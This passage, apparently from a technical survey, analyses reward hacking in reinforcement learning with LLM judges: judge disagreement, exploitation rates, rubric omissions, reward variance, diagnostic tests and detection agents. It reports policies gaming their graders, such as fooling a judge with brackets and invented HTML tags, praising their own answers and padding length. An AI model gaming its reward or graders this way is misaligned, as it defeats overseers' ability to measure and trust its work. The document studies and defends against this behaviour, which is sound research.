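$$P(\text{the judge chooses A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_k w_k d_k)}}$$

Each judge's weights were nearly the same when fitted to different halves of the data, but the average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.61. It was still only 0.58 when every judge's weights were fitted to the same majority attribute verdicts, so differences in the judges' own attribute verdicts can't explain all of the variation in their weights.

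Two judges can weight the same qualities differently and still agree on most pairs of answers. Suppose one judge gives accuracy a weight of 2 and detail a weight of 1, and another does the reverse. If differences in accuracy and detail are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the judges choose the same answer in about 80% of pairs. They disagree when one answer is more accurate and the other is sufficiently more detailed. Training can make such pairs much more common.

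The 85.9% figure needs several qualifications. It covers only about 22% of the attribute comparisons on pairs with different winners, because in the rest at least one judge gave no consistent verdict. If Cao and colleagues used each judge's first verdict without checking its consistency, agreement fell to 69.5%, where 50% is chance. If they also counted "no clear difference" as a verdict, the judges agreed less about attributes than about winners after correcting for chance. The average also conceals large differences between attributes:

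| Attribute | Agreement when two judges chose different winners |
|---|---|
| Verbosity | 96.2% |
| Harmfulness | 94.0% |
| Insightfulness | 86.1% |
| Final-answer correctness | 66.4% |
| Factual accuracy | 64.3% |
| Internal consistency | 60.3% |

Many of the 87 attributes, such as verbosity, detail and breadth, are easy to see and tend to correlate with length. A list with more questions about correctness would probably have produced a lower average.

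Another of their tests suggests that perception matters at least as much as weights. A judge's own attribute verdicts and weights predicted 82.2% of its choices. Substituting another judge's weights lowered this to 79.9%, and substituting another judge's verdicts lowered it to 73.9%. Cao and colleagues caution that the two substitutions aren't equally large changes, so the comparison doesn't show which source of disagreement matters more.

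The results suggest that judges mostly agree about answers' visible qualities but weight them differently, whereas they often disagree about correctness itself. Fitting new weights to reference labels raised the judges' average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0% on new pairs, without changing any attribute verdicts. But new weights can't establish which of two factual claims is true, so disagreements about correctness need an exact check or an expert.

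### What to report about two judges

An audit should use several answers per prompt from the policy that the developer is about to train, without adding obviously bad ones. A single correlation isn't enough even for a simple comparison with people. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 also passed a test based on $\kappa$. The following figures cover the main ways in which a high average can mislead:

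| Figure to report | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Correlation between the judges' scores, overall and within prompts | Agreement only about which prompts got better answers |
| Share of pairs that each judge ties | Choices that depend on random tie-breaking |
| Recovery, using each judge's scores in turn as the reference | How much one judge's score suffers when the other chooses |
| Average score from each judge | A difference in strictness |
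| Agreement, $\kappa$ and all four counts for each criterion | Agreement that comes from a very common verdict |
| Agreement on attributes and the fitted weights, with the share of comparisons counted | Whether the judges see different qualities or value them differently |
| Each judge's agreement with its own earlier verdicts | Disagreement that comes from inconsistent grading |

If a judge repeats its own verdict on only 85% of pairs and agrees with another judge on 80%, its inconsistency could explain most of their disagreement. Han and Kim had each judge decide about 500 battles three times, and the share with the same result every time ranged from 81% for GPT-6 Luna to 100% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. If both judges were as consistent as Flash-Lite, 80% agreement would be much stronger evidence that they have different preferences.

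## Why do judges that agree before training reward different behaviour during it?

Two judges can agree about the starting policy's answers, even when they compare answers to the same prompt, and still disagree later in training. Their agreement depends partly on which answers they compare, and training changes those answers.

### Two judges that weight the same features differently

Suppose two judges look at the same two features of an answer, its completeness $a$ and its accuracy $b$. One gives most weight to completeness and the other to accuracy:

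$$J_{\text{comp}} = 0.8a + 0.2b, \qquad J_{\text{acc}} = 0.2a + 0.8b$$

Real judges differ in this way too, as Cao and colleagues found when they estimated attribute weights. If both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, the correlation between the judges' scores is

$$\frac{0.32 + 0.68\rho}{0.68 + 0.32\rho}$$

| Correlation between completeness and accuracy | Correlation between the judges |
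|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.47 |
| −0.5 | −0.04 |

Each judge uses the same weights in every row. Their scores differ by $0.6(a - b)$, so if complete answers are usually accurate too, few answers in a test set would reveal the difference.

The judges can also agree because one feature barely varies. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, but the standard deviation of accuracy is only 0.1. The answers then differ mostly in completeness, so both judges rank them mainly by that, and the judges' scores have a correlation of 0.94.

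Now suppose a developer trains a policy with the completeness judge. As in the earlier example of accuracy and polish, answers have limited room and the policy always moves in the direction that raises its reward fastest. Here $a^2 + b^2$ can't exceed 1, and the policy starts at 0.3 on both features:

| Stage | Completeness | Accuracy | Completeness judge (training reward) | Accuracy judge (evaluation) |
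|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Answer is full | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| End of training | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.39 |

In the last stage, the training reward rises by 0.02 while the evaluation score falls by 0.15. Training with the accuracy judge would have the opposite effect, with final scores of 0.82 from that judge and 0.39 from the completeness judge. A balanced answer would score 0.71 with both.

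The evaluation score doesn't measure how much worse the answers have become. If people value the two features equally, true quality rises from 0.30 to 0.67 and then falls to 0.61, which is much smaller than the drop in the accuracy judge's score.

This example can resemble three kinds of Goodhart's law, depending on how the policy raises its reward. If the features have a correlation of 0.8 and a developer only selects among ordinary answers, the accuracy judge's score rises by 0.92 points for each point of training reward, as it would with a little regressional noise. The correlation of 0.92 measured before training predicts only the effect of this selection. If training adds completeness without changing accuracy, the score rises by only 0.25 points, as causal Goodhart predicts. When the answers run out of room, the score falls as the training reward rises, which resembles extremal Goodhart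 because the relation has reversed in a region that the original answers rarely reached.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a more general result about rewards that increase with every feature people care about but trade the features off differently. When the possible answers are bounded, for any point where no feature can improve without another getting worse, some such reward will lead a strong enough optimizer to that point. One of these points in the example is an answer with completeness 1 and accuracy 0, which earns 0.2 from the accuracy judge. A reward that always gives credit for accuracy can therefore still train a policy to give up accuracy entirely. Cross and colleagues prove that such rewards exist but not that developers are likely to end up with one.

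### Agreement during real training runs

Reward models trained on the same data can still disagree. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then made five reward models from each. On a summarization task, the 25 largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds chose different summaries from the same 16 more than half the time.

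The reward models agreed less about how to rank a policy's summaries as the policy trained against one of them. Agreement fell most when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models came from different pretraining seeds. Averaging or otherwise combining five reward models reduced reward hacking, but policies still exploited preferences that all five shared, such as one for wordy summaries.

Even a tiny difference between judges can change what a policy learns. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used GRPO to train models of 1 to 2 billion parameters to write lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model that had been given a favourite animal, and it scored each list by the probability it assigned to that list. A matching run used a judge with a different favourite animal. At least 96% of the judges' effect on the policies was common to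 both judges, but in 17 of 48 experiments the policy's preference moved detectably towards its judge's animal.

When Kim and Choi removed only the difference between the two judges' rewards, the effect disappeared. The judges' shared preferences push both policies in the same direction, while the small difference accumulates over many updates. The shifts were small, and scoring text by its probability is unlike ordinary grading, so the experiment mainly shows that judges that agree almost perfectly can still train policies differently.

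*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking using this pattern. A proxy must correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and optimizing it must leave the true reward lower than it was at the start. One example is a traffic simulator that uses average speed as a proxy for short journeys. The proxy works well for ordinary driving but not after a policy has optimized for speed. In the two-feature example, the accuracy judge's score ends at 0.39, above its initial 0.30, so the policy would not count as reward hacking under this definition even if that judge measured true quality.

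Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a penalty on moving away from the starting policy can guarantee an improvement in the true reward. The penalty uses chi-squared divergence rather than KL distance, and it can be weaker when the initial correlation is stronger. Agreement before training is therefore useful evidence about policies that stay close to the starting one.

### A weak training judge and a strong one

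Both judges in the two-feature example measured the features correctly, but Mahmoud and colleagues studied judges that make mistakes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. In each field, they used GPT-4o-mini to provide the reward in one run and the stronger gpt-oss-120b in another, keeping all other training settings the same. The evaluation panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

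On the starting policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

To see how much of a policy's progress the panel would reject, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an *exploitation rate*. Every 25 training steps, they had the policy answer 300 test prompts. For criterion $k$ with weight $w_k$, let $N_k$ be 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and let $U_k$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it now. Otherwise each is 0. Then

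$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k U_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

For example, if the training judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one with weight 3, the rate is 30%. The four runs gave these results:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

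The initial rate was 39%, even though the judge agrees with the panel on 83% of criteria, because the early answers met few criteria and wrong credits therefore made up a large share of all credits. GPT-4o-mini wrongly rejected 6.8% of all medical criteria and wrongly credited 10.3%. If answers met 25% of their criteria, it would credit 28.5% in total (25 − 6.8 + 10.3), and about 36% of those credits would be wrong.

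The rate can also rise because genuine progress slows. If a judge gives 40 new credits wrongly and 60 correctly, the rate is 40% with equal weights. If the correct credits fall to 20, the rate rises to 67% even though the judge makes no more mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues report that training with GPT-4o-mini also produced more wrong credits, so slower progress can't be the whole explanation.

The panel's scores support the same conclusion. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score rose from 24.6% to 37.9% by step 250, then fell to 36.0% by step 450 while the training reward kept rising. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at 29.3% and ended at 27.7%, while the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b ended at 31.6%. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge experiment with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about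 25 points.

Each policy was trained only once, so some of the differences could come from chance. The judges were also compared with medical experts, using the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts. Panel members scored from 79.7 to 80.9, the strong training judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored 80.2, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. Because gpt-oss-120b matched the experts about as well as the panel did, some of its apparent mistakes may be the panel's. GPT-4o-mini scored only about four points lower than gpt-oss-120b, yet it produced roughly seven times as many wrong credits during training.

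### How the training judges misread criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to explain 53,447 wrong credits, then grouped the explanations:

| Mistake by the training judge | Share of wrong credits |
|---|---|
| Accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion | 36.0% |
| Credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported | 34.6% |
| Accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic | 29.4% |

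These shares barely changed during training and were almost the same for both training judges. Training seems to have produced more of the mistakes the judges already made, though such broad groups could hide new kinds of mistakes.

A judge's weakness may also stay hidden until the policy finds it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect graders, describes an experiment in which researchers gave judges eight known biases. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and took longer to exploit biases less related to the task.

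Calling three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper check that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric $C$ in its instructions. They then compare the probability that the policy gives those answers without and with the rubric, averaging over the $|y|$ tokens in each answer:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, C)}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)}{|y|}\right]$$

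They call this the *self-internalization gap*. It is usually negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without seeing the rubric as it would write with it. In all four runs, the gap correlated at 0.91 or higher with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. A developer could use the gap's peak to decide when to stop training. However, the gap uses answers written to satisfy the rubric as the target, so it can't reveal anything the rubric leaves out.

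### The same judges with and without the rubric

The medical run with gpt-oss-120b looked successful by these measures. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare the final policy's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

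| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics may explain why. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as at least three symptoms of a disease, and only 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding a fault. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and fault criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

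The judges without the rubric still had instructions that favour short answers. They had to rate conciseness and relevance, and to judge factual correctness by the number of false claims, not the share of claims that are false. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the share of their claims that were false hardly changed. Correctness may therefore have fallen partly because longer answers make more claims. No people took part in this comparison, so we don't know how many would accept the extra length for the sake of completeness.

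The same policy's overall rating without a rubric fell less on HealthBench prompts, by 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that effects were weaker there because HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced. That could explain why judges with and without the rubric agreed more often, but not why the rating without a rubric fell less, because the policy did not train on HealthBench's rubrics. A better explanation may be that the answers lengthened less on those prompts.

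Overall quality fell less after training with a stronger judge, even when rated by judges without a rubric. In ratings by GPT-5.4 alone, quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 after training with gpt-oss-120b. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### Misread criteria and missing criteria

If the training judge misapplies the criteria, a more accurate judge can help. If the criteria omit something important, even a judge that applies them perfectly will reward the wrong answers, so the developer has to add criteria or change their weights. *Checking the Checkers* gives some evidence that the rubric itself matters. Policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when trained on rubrics written with reference answers, and 32.0 when the rubrics were written without them.

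*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses rewards that omit something people care about. In its model, resources are limited and each feature has a minimum value. If optimization converges, every omitted feature ends up at its minimum, because reducing it frees resources for the features that earn reward.

Their example is a recommendation system with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four features, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. Moving resources towards the rewarded features first raises the total to 20, when all four are at 5. If the minimum is zero, optimization ends with the rewarded features at about 7.1 each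 and the others at 0, for a total of 14.1. A developer who stopped at 20 would have no reason to suspect that the reward omitted two features that mattered.

Mahmoud and colleagues do not sort their results into the four kinds of Goodhart's law. A tentative assignment looks like this:

| Kind | Judge misreads the criteria | Criteria omit something |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Could explain the strong judge's steady exploitation rate, but not the weak judge's rising rate on its own | Unlikely as the main cause, because removing grading noise would leave the omission |
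| Causal | Plausible, if the policy mentions a topic without making the required claim | The best fit, because adding content raises the reward without making the answer better overall |
| Extremal | Possible, though the stable mix of mistakes is mild evidence against it | Plausible when answers are so long that more content makes them worse |
| Adversarial | Untested | Untested |

The claim that the missing criteria caused the decline is the most convincing entry, but the evidence for it is still a correlation between inclusion criteria, length and false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the rubrics' weights or adding criteria that penalize specific faults. If a policy trained on such a rubric stayed accurate and concise, that would be much stronger evidence for the claim.

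### Reward variance

Two judges can also rank answers equally well and still train a policy at very different speeds. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this by *reward variance*, which measures how far apart a reward places the policy's own answers to a prompt:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[R(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\left[(R(x,y) - R(x,y'))^2\right]$$

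Suppose one reward gives four answers 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and another gives them 0.48, 0.46, 0.44 and 0.42. Both rank the answers identically, so they have the same accuracy, but the variance of the first set of scores is 225 times that of the second. When the scores are close together, each update only weakly favours one answer over another.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. In this example, the minimum time would be about six times as long for the closely spaced scores. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slow.

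They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with the scores of a separate reward model serving as the truth. Their own reward models learned from different mixtures of the policy's answers and answers from an existing dataset. They also took the true scores and squeezed them together without changing their order. All the rewards were on a common scale, so the variances in the table are comparable:

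| Reward | Accuracy on the dataset's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the training prompts used the policy's answers | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.56 |
| A quarter used the policy's answers | 75.4% | 61.6% | 0.44 |
| None used the policy's answers | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.31 |
| True scores, squeezed together | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The three trained reward models would look interchangeable on the dataset, but their accuracy and variance differed on the policy's own answers. Across the rewards in the experiment, the gain in the true score after one pass through the training data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Training on the squeezed scores raised true quality more slowly than training on less accurate rewards did.

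Accuracy still matters. Razin and colleagues built the squeezed reward to separate accuracy from variance. In longer runs, the less accurate rewards stopped helping sooner and could eventually reduce the true score. Accuracy matters more for best-of-*n*, where a perfectly accurate reward is always the best choice.

Reward variance also depends on the policy, and in further experiments the best reward model differed from one policy to another. In the two-feature example, if a policy's answers have a standard deviation of 1 in completeness but only 0.1 in accuracy, the completeness judge's scores have a variance of 0.64 and the accuracy judge's have a variance of 0.05, so the accuracy judge would barely separate the answers. If the answers varied mainly in accuracy, the accuracy judge's scores would vary more than the completeness judge's.

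GRPO makes the effect harder to predict because dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges small differences, including those caused by noise. Suppose grading noise has a variance of 0.04. If the quality of the answers to a prompt has a variance of 1, noise accounts for about 4% of the variance in their rewards. If quality has a variance of only 0.01, noise accounts for 80%, yet GRPO gives both groups the same spread of advantages. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that noise in the update can grow in inverse proportion to reward variance. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), training with a reward model produced better and more varied answers without this division.

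Reward variance may help explain why reward models with similar accuracy led to such different policies in Wen and colleagues' experiments, though they did not test this explanation. Variance also affects how developers should compare two training judges. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's score the most for every policy, but the model was too inaccurate for true quality to rise as much. After the same number of steps, training with a judge like this may produce a wider gap between training reward and evaluation score partly because the policy has moved further. Comparing the two runs at the same KL distance from the starting policy would reduce this effect.

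## Which tests tell the four kinds apart, and how well have they been checked?

A widening gap between the training reward and the evaluation judge's score could have several causes, and so could a judge's score that rises and then falls. To identify the cause, a developer has to change something, such as the answers, the reward or the policy's beliefs, and see how that affects the gap.

| Observed pattern | Kinds it fits | Test | What each kind predicts |
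|---|---|---|---|
| The gap widens while the judge's score rises | Regressional, causal, early extremal | Train a second copy of the training grader from another random seed and have it score the same answers | Regressional: its scores are lower by the amount expected from the starting answers. Causal: both copies make the same mistake on early and late answers. Extremal: the scores drop further than expected, or both copies make a mistake that appears only on late answers |
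| The judge's score rises and then falls | Mainly extremal | Retrain the reward on people's scores for late answers, and compare it with one retrained on as many new scores for starting answers | Extremal: only the scores for late answers help much. Regressional: both sets help about equally |
| The gap follows one feature | Causal, extremal | Remove the feature from late answers and add it to starting ones | Causal: the reward changes but quality doesn't, in both sets. Extremal: the feature improves starting answers but not late ones |
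| Answers seem aimed at the grader | Adversarial, or another kind by accident | Give copies of the policy opposite beliefs about what the grader and users want | Adversarial: the behaviour follows the grader. Accidental: it hardly changes |
| Both scores rise but people see no improvement | Any kind, if both graders share the error | Repeat the other tests with people or an exact check in place of the judge | As in the other rows |

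The judge needs checking first because the size of the gap depends on it. The belief test comes last because it takes a lot of resources and works best when there is a particular feature to test for.

### A diverging run, step by step

Suppose a developer trains a policy to answer medical questions. The training reward comes from an LLM judge that the developer fine-tuned on people's scores for the starting policy's answers. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 100:

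| Grader | Start | Step 300 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 50 | 62 | 74 |
| Evaluation judge | 50 | 58 | 54 |
| People | 50 | 59 | 56 |

The gap between the two judges has grown by 20 points. To check the evaluation judge, the developer had people score 200 answers from each checkpoint without telling them which checkpoint each answer came from. Their scores confirm that quality fell after step 300, but the judge rates the final answers 2 points lower than people do. This difference could be due to chance, since the 6-point gain in people's scores has a standard error of 1.5 points if scores vary between answers with a standard deviation of 15 points.

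The developer then measures noise by having the training judge grade the final answers again. The average is still 74, as expected, because random grading errors average out when nobody has picked the answers for their first scores.

Errors that the training judge repeats don't average out, because the policy can learn to write answers that the judge overrates. The developer therefore fine-tunes a second copy of the judge with a different random seed. This copy also gives the starting answers an average of 50, but it gives the final answers 71. Starting answers that the first copy scores 8 points above average are only 7 points above average on the second. At that ratio, a 24-point gain on the first copy becomes a 21-point gain on the second, so noise already measurable before training explains the 3-point difference.

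Reading the answers shows that nearly all the final ones end with a summary that repeats the advice, while few of the starting ones do. Removing the summaries lowers the training reward by 9 points but leaves the other two scores unchanged. Adding summaries to starting answers raises their reward by about as much without improving people's scores. The training judge therefore overrated summaries from the beginning, and causal Goodhart explains 9 points of the gap.

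Even without the summaries, the final answers are unusual because they list a dozen or more side effects, while the starting answers rarely list more than four. The developer collects people's scores for 2,000 late answers and 2,000 more starting answers, then fine-tunes a new judge on each set together with the old scores. With the summaries removed, the judge trained on more starting answers still overrates the final answers by 6 points, compared with only 1 point for the judge trained on late answers. Both judges had the same amount of new data, so the 5-point difference is probably due to extremal Goodhart.

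| Source of the gap | Points |
|---|---|
| Evaluation judge too harsh on the final answers | 2 |
| Noise specific to one copy of the training judge (regressional) | 3 |
| Credit for summaries (causal) | 9 |
| Unfamiliar long lists (extremal) | 5 |
| Unexplained | 1 |

Finally, the developer trains one copy of the policy to believe that the grader likes summaries and users dislike them, and another copy to believe the reverse. Suppose the first copy writes summaries in 93% of its answers and the second in 89%. If other checks show that both copies believe what they were taught, the summaries are mostly a habit. Rates of 95% and 20% would show that the policy was following its grader, and the 9 points would be both causal and adversarial. The adversarial diagnosis has no separate row because it explains why the policy writes summaries, while the causal diagnosis explains why the summaries widen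 the gap.

This run has two main causes, and a different order of tests could have hidden one of them. If some late answers had no summary, people's scores for late answers would also have trained the new judge not to reward summaries. Retraining first would then have removed 14 points of the gap at once, and the developer might have attributed all of them to extremal Goodhart. The 14-point total assumes that the two effects are additive. If summaries earned more credit in answers with long lists, the 9 points and the 5 points would overlap.

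### Choosing which answers to label

The retraining test can miss extremal Goodhart if the sample people label leaves out the answers the judge overrates. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) study judges that are accurate on typical answers but overrate a few rare ones. Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting policy's answers is of a kind that the judge badly overrates. A sample of 200 answers from that policy has only an 18% chance of including one. But if training multiplies the odds of this kind of answer by 8,000, it will make up 89% of the trained policy's answers.

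*Envelope sampling* draws answers for labelling from the policy that training against the uncorrected judge would produce. It gives extra weight to the rarer answers, because correcting the judge will change which answers training favours. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), correcting the judge with labels on the original model's answers left the reward hacking in place, while labels from envelope sampling reduced it. A developer who has labelled only the original model's answers therefore can't rule out extremal Goodhart when retraining fails.

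The method's guarantee assumes that true quality and the corrected judge's scores both stay close to the original judge's scores. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually can't verify this assumption.

### What the response to a remedy reveals

Retraining on late answers helps tell the kinds of Goodhart's law apart because they predict different results. Many other remedies would help whatever the cause, so their success doesn't identify it. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, for example, the judge's score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same path, much as stopping the run early would.

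In the invented run, a penalty that held the policy near its state at step 300 would leave the judge's final score at 58 instead of 54, whether the later decline came from unfamiliar answers, a limit on length or the judge's own mistakes. Gao and colleagues found that, at the same KL distance, such a penalty raised the training reward without raising the judge's score, which widened the gap between them. They warn that these results may depend heavily on the training settings.

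*Gradient regularization* tries to be more selective. The gradient gives the direction in which a change to the policy's parameters would raise the reward fastest, and its size, or norm, measures how steeply the reward would rise. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalize this norm during training. If $J(\phi)$ is the average reward of a policy with parameters $\phi$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty, the policy maximizes

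$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

The penalty steers training away from narrow peaks, where a small change to the policy would change the reward a lot. If true quality varies smoothly, a grader that gives very different rewards to two similar answers must be wrong about at least one of them, so narrow peaks are more likely to be grading errors. The proof covers only continuous outputs, and text isn't continuous, so the evidence for language models comes from experiments.

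In the most relevant experiment, Qwen2.5 policies learned to solve school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. A Qwen2.5 judge with 1.5 billion parameters saw the correct answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5. For comparison, other runs used a reward based on an exact check of the final answer and its format. The table shows true accuracy on new problems:

| Method | 0.5B policy, LLM judge | 1.5B policy, LLM judge | 0.5B policy, exact check | 1.5B policy, exact check |
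|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without a penalty, the policy learned to fool the LLM judge with many brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient norm rose as the exploitation began, so it could warn of it without a second judge.

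Gradient regularization clearly worked better than a KL penalty here, but the improvement doesn't show which kind of Goodhart's law applied. The method also raised accuracy by about 3 to 4 points when an exact check supplied the reward, so a benefit from it doesn't show that the policy had been fooling a judge. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute that gain to the policy focusing less on the easy reward for formatting.

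More direct evidence comes from a summarization task in which a separate reward model's scores were treated as the truth. Within each stage of training, the training reward became more accurate on the policy's current answers as the gradient norm fell. This supports using the norm as a rough sign of whether the reward is still accurate for the current policy.

Gradient regularization could miss a smooth error entirely. For example, a reward that rises slightly with every extra sentence may have no narrow peak to avoid. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty might favour a broad but wrong peak, in which case a low gradient norm would be misleading. A run that doesn't improve under gradient regularization could therefore still have a badly flawed reward.

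### A known flaw with two explanations

Even when we know exactly what is wrong with a reward, we don't always know why the policy's answers got worse. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on legal questions with a reward that depended on the number of citations, legal terms and words, but not on whether the answer was right. On 320 yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%.

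Nearly all of the drop came from missing answers. The share of responses with a properly formatted final answer fell from 90% to 10.9%. The reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, but the software cut every response off after 256 tokens, and the answer was supposed to come last. The policy may have learned to avoid committing to an answer, or the limit may have cut its responses off before they reached one.

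Sahoo and Shenk note that testing the same policy with a higher limit would distinguish these explanations, but they leave that test to future work. If most of the answers reappeared, the policy had been reaching the original limit before it could answer.

One of their own diagnostic scores also helped little. It was meant to measure how much a response looked like a lawyer's work, but it depended mostly on length, and the training reward also rose with length. The score would have risen for any policy that wrote more. A diagnostic is more useful if it measures something that the training reward doesn't.

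### CHERRL: adding a known bias to a judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the cause of a divergence known by adding it themselves. In their environment, CHERRL, one LLM judge scores each answer against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge looks for one particular feature and sets $b$ to 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The training reward is

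$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

The clean score is the measure of quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in eight runs, one for each of four features on each of two datasets, HealthBench and the instruction-following dataset VerInstruct. The features were particular words, a warm tone, praise for the answer itself and a fixed format.

In six runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the clean score levelled off or fell while the training reward kept rising. In the other two runs, the bonus rewarded a warm tone on VerInstruct and a fixed format on HealthBench. The policy did not exploit it in either run, probably because these features were rare in its early answers. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a policy first exploits the flaw that earns the most rewards at the start.

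The harm varied. Training on HealthBench without any bonus raised a policy's benchmark score from 42.8 to 47.4. The policy that learned to use the favoured words scored 44.4 and the one that learned the warm tone scored 43.2, both slightly higher than before training. The one that learned to praise itself fell to 36.1.

To find when exploitation began, Wang, Hao and colleagues tracked the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers that used the feature. They defined the onset as the first step at which both measures, after smoothing, passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds, took the most common onset as the reference and reported the full range.

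In CHERRL, the training reward minus the clean score is $0.5b$, so the gap is half the share of answers that received the bonus. A gap of 0.10 means 20% of answers received it. The reference onset therefore shows when a feature spread, whether or not quality had stopped improving by then.

With this definition, the clean judge's errors cancel out of the gap, but they still affect the claim that quality levelled off. Two of the researchers scored answers from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average. That is reasonably close, but they checked few steps and knew the project well.

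### How closely did detectors find the onset?

Wang, Hao and colleagues then tested whether AI agents could find the onset from information that developers normally have, namely the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores. Their own agent, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), compares early and late answers, proposes what has changed and searches for the step at which the change began. These are its results with the model Qwen3.5-plus:

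| Run | Reference onset (range) | RHDA's estimate | RHDA's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | Comments about the answer itself |
| VerInstruct, favoured words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | Wordiness and overuse of "empower" |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | A format template |
| HealthBench, favoured words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Longer answers |
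| HealthBench, warm tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Padding with comments about the answer |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Self-praise |

The estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. Most of the error came from the format run, where the feature spread so gradually that the reference covers 142 steps. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by an average of 33 steps using the same model. Two simpler monitors, which read the policy's reasoning at fixed intervals, raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

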